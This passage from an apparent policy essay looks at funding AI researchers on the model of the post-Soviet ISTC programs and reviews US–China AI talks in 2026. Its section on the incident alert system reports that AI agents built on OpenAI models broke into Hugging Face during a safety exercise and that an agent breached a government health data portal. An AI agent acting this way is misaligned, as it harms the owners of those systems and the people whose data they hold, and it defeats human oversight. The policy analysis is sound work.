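The harm from a leak is harder to estimate. The $100 billion assumed for a nuclear defection doesn't carry over to AI, because as long as Chinese companies publish their models, a foreign laboratory that fails to hire one researcher can still download the work of hundreds. Under a halt that also stopped new releases, know-how would become scarcer and each departure would matter more. The case for the fund is therefore strongest under such a halt, which is also when the situation would resemble Russia's after 1991.

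### What a scheme would need

The Russian programs suggest four conditions:

1. Both governments have to consent, and go on consenting. The ISTC needed Russia's consent for every project there. Beijing already restricts travel by some AI researchers and would probably see foreign salaries as recruitment. The consent would have to protect the researchers later as well, since Russian scientists went to prison over European projects that their institutes had approved. Roach wants a rule in the science agreement against detaining academics or barring them from leaving. Washington's consent is uncertain too. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thought this left Trump less able to deliver what he promised.

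2. The money has to reach the people who are the real risk. In AI these are the researchers and engineers who have trained very large models, including some who publish nothing and some who have already left their companies. Lists of authors would miss many of them, so the companies would have to share their payroll records. The US Energy Department had no such records for its Russian projects and could not show that it was paying the right people.

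3. The payer has to be able to stop paying, and the recipient has to believe it. A government can end a monthly salary or cut off access to a model over the internet. It cannot take back what someone learned in a joint laboratory or recover a copy of the weights. NASA's payments were a weak threat because the station needed Russian parts.

4. Neither side should come to depend on the other without the other depending on it. A joint laboratory running on American chips would leave China where NASA was when only Soyuz could reach the station. China has its own hold on the supply chain, since it is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency data cited by The Standard. But both countries are trying to end these dependencies, so a scheme could not count on them for long.

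OpenSeek fails the withdrawal test, and MacAskill's project would make outsiders depend on the United States. A fund for researchers idled by a halt does better because both governments would already have consented in the agreement to halt. Without such an agreement, China has little reason to let foreigners pay its researchers, since it can pay them itself. Russia closed the ISTC's Moscow office once it no longer needed the grants.

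### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about payments. They held their first dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed there that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted the Chinese commerce ministry as placing the dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

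Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington days later. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI), with another exchange due by November. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

Before the November meeting, Bessent expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also reported that the talks would cover testing and the incident channel.

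The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, with few concrete results. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA found that no written statement included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would be checked. Trump announced "joint guardrails" without details or a timetable. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for coordination on safety risks and keeping AI under human control. It does not mention the incident channel.

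By late November the two governments had an unwritten understanding about weapons and a plan for an alert system, but they had announced no joint research and no limit on what either country's companies may build or publish. The two leaders are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The alert system would need a lot of work before anyone could use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a severity threshold. Two incidents show why the system is needed. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

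Trump also said on 20 November that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same article Cui Fan, a Chinese economics professor, suggested that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. His reading fits American conduct in November well, since the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. It also suggests that a joint laboratory is unlikely under this administration.

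### Joint safety research

Joint work on testing models is a smaller step, and both governments have at least hinted that they want it. Researchers could compare how they check whether a model deceives its users or escapes its controls, without revealing how they train their models. But a good test of whether a model can break into computers also teaches the tester something about how to do it, so the two sides would probably have to start with tests for accidents and leave tests for cyberattacks until later.

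The Hugging Face break-in points to a problem that joint work might help solve. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models blocked his staff when they tried to use the models for defense. They fought off the American agents with an open Chinese model. Chinese and American researchers could work together on how a model should tell a defender from an attacker, with little loss to either country.

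Inclusion payments of $235,000 each to 200 senior researchers would cost $47 million a year, only a little more than the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) approved in an average year up to 1998. Some of that money should pay for time and travel on both sides, since the ISTC's grants left out the Western partners.

The ISTC still exists in Kazakhstan and already has rules for consent, audits and tax-free pay. China is not a member and might not want to join a body with that history, but negotiators could save some time by starting from its rules. Researchers would also need a legal basis that the current US–China science agreement doesn't give them, and some assurance that they could travel to meetings and return home.

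Research of this kind would not keep anyone from taking a job abroad, and nobody should fund it as a nonproliferation program today. It would become useful for that purpose if governments later agreed to a halt. At the UN, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. People who have trained large models are best able to tell whether someone is secretly training one. Checking compliance would therefore give some of the idled researchers civilian work that uses their skills, which the Russian programs seldom provided. Contacts from earlier joint research would make this cooperation easier, as contacts from the 1988 test measurements did for the American and Russian weapons laboratories after 1991.
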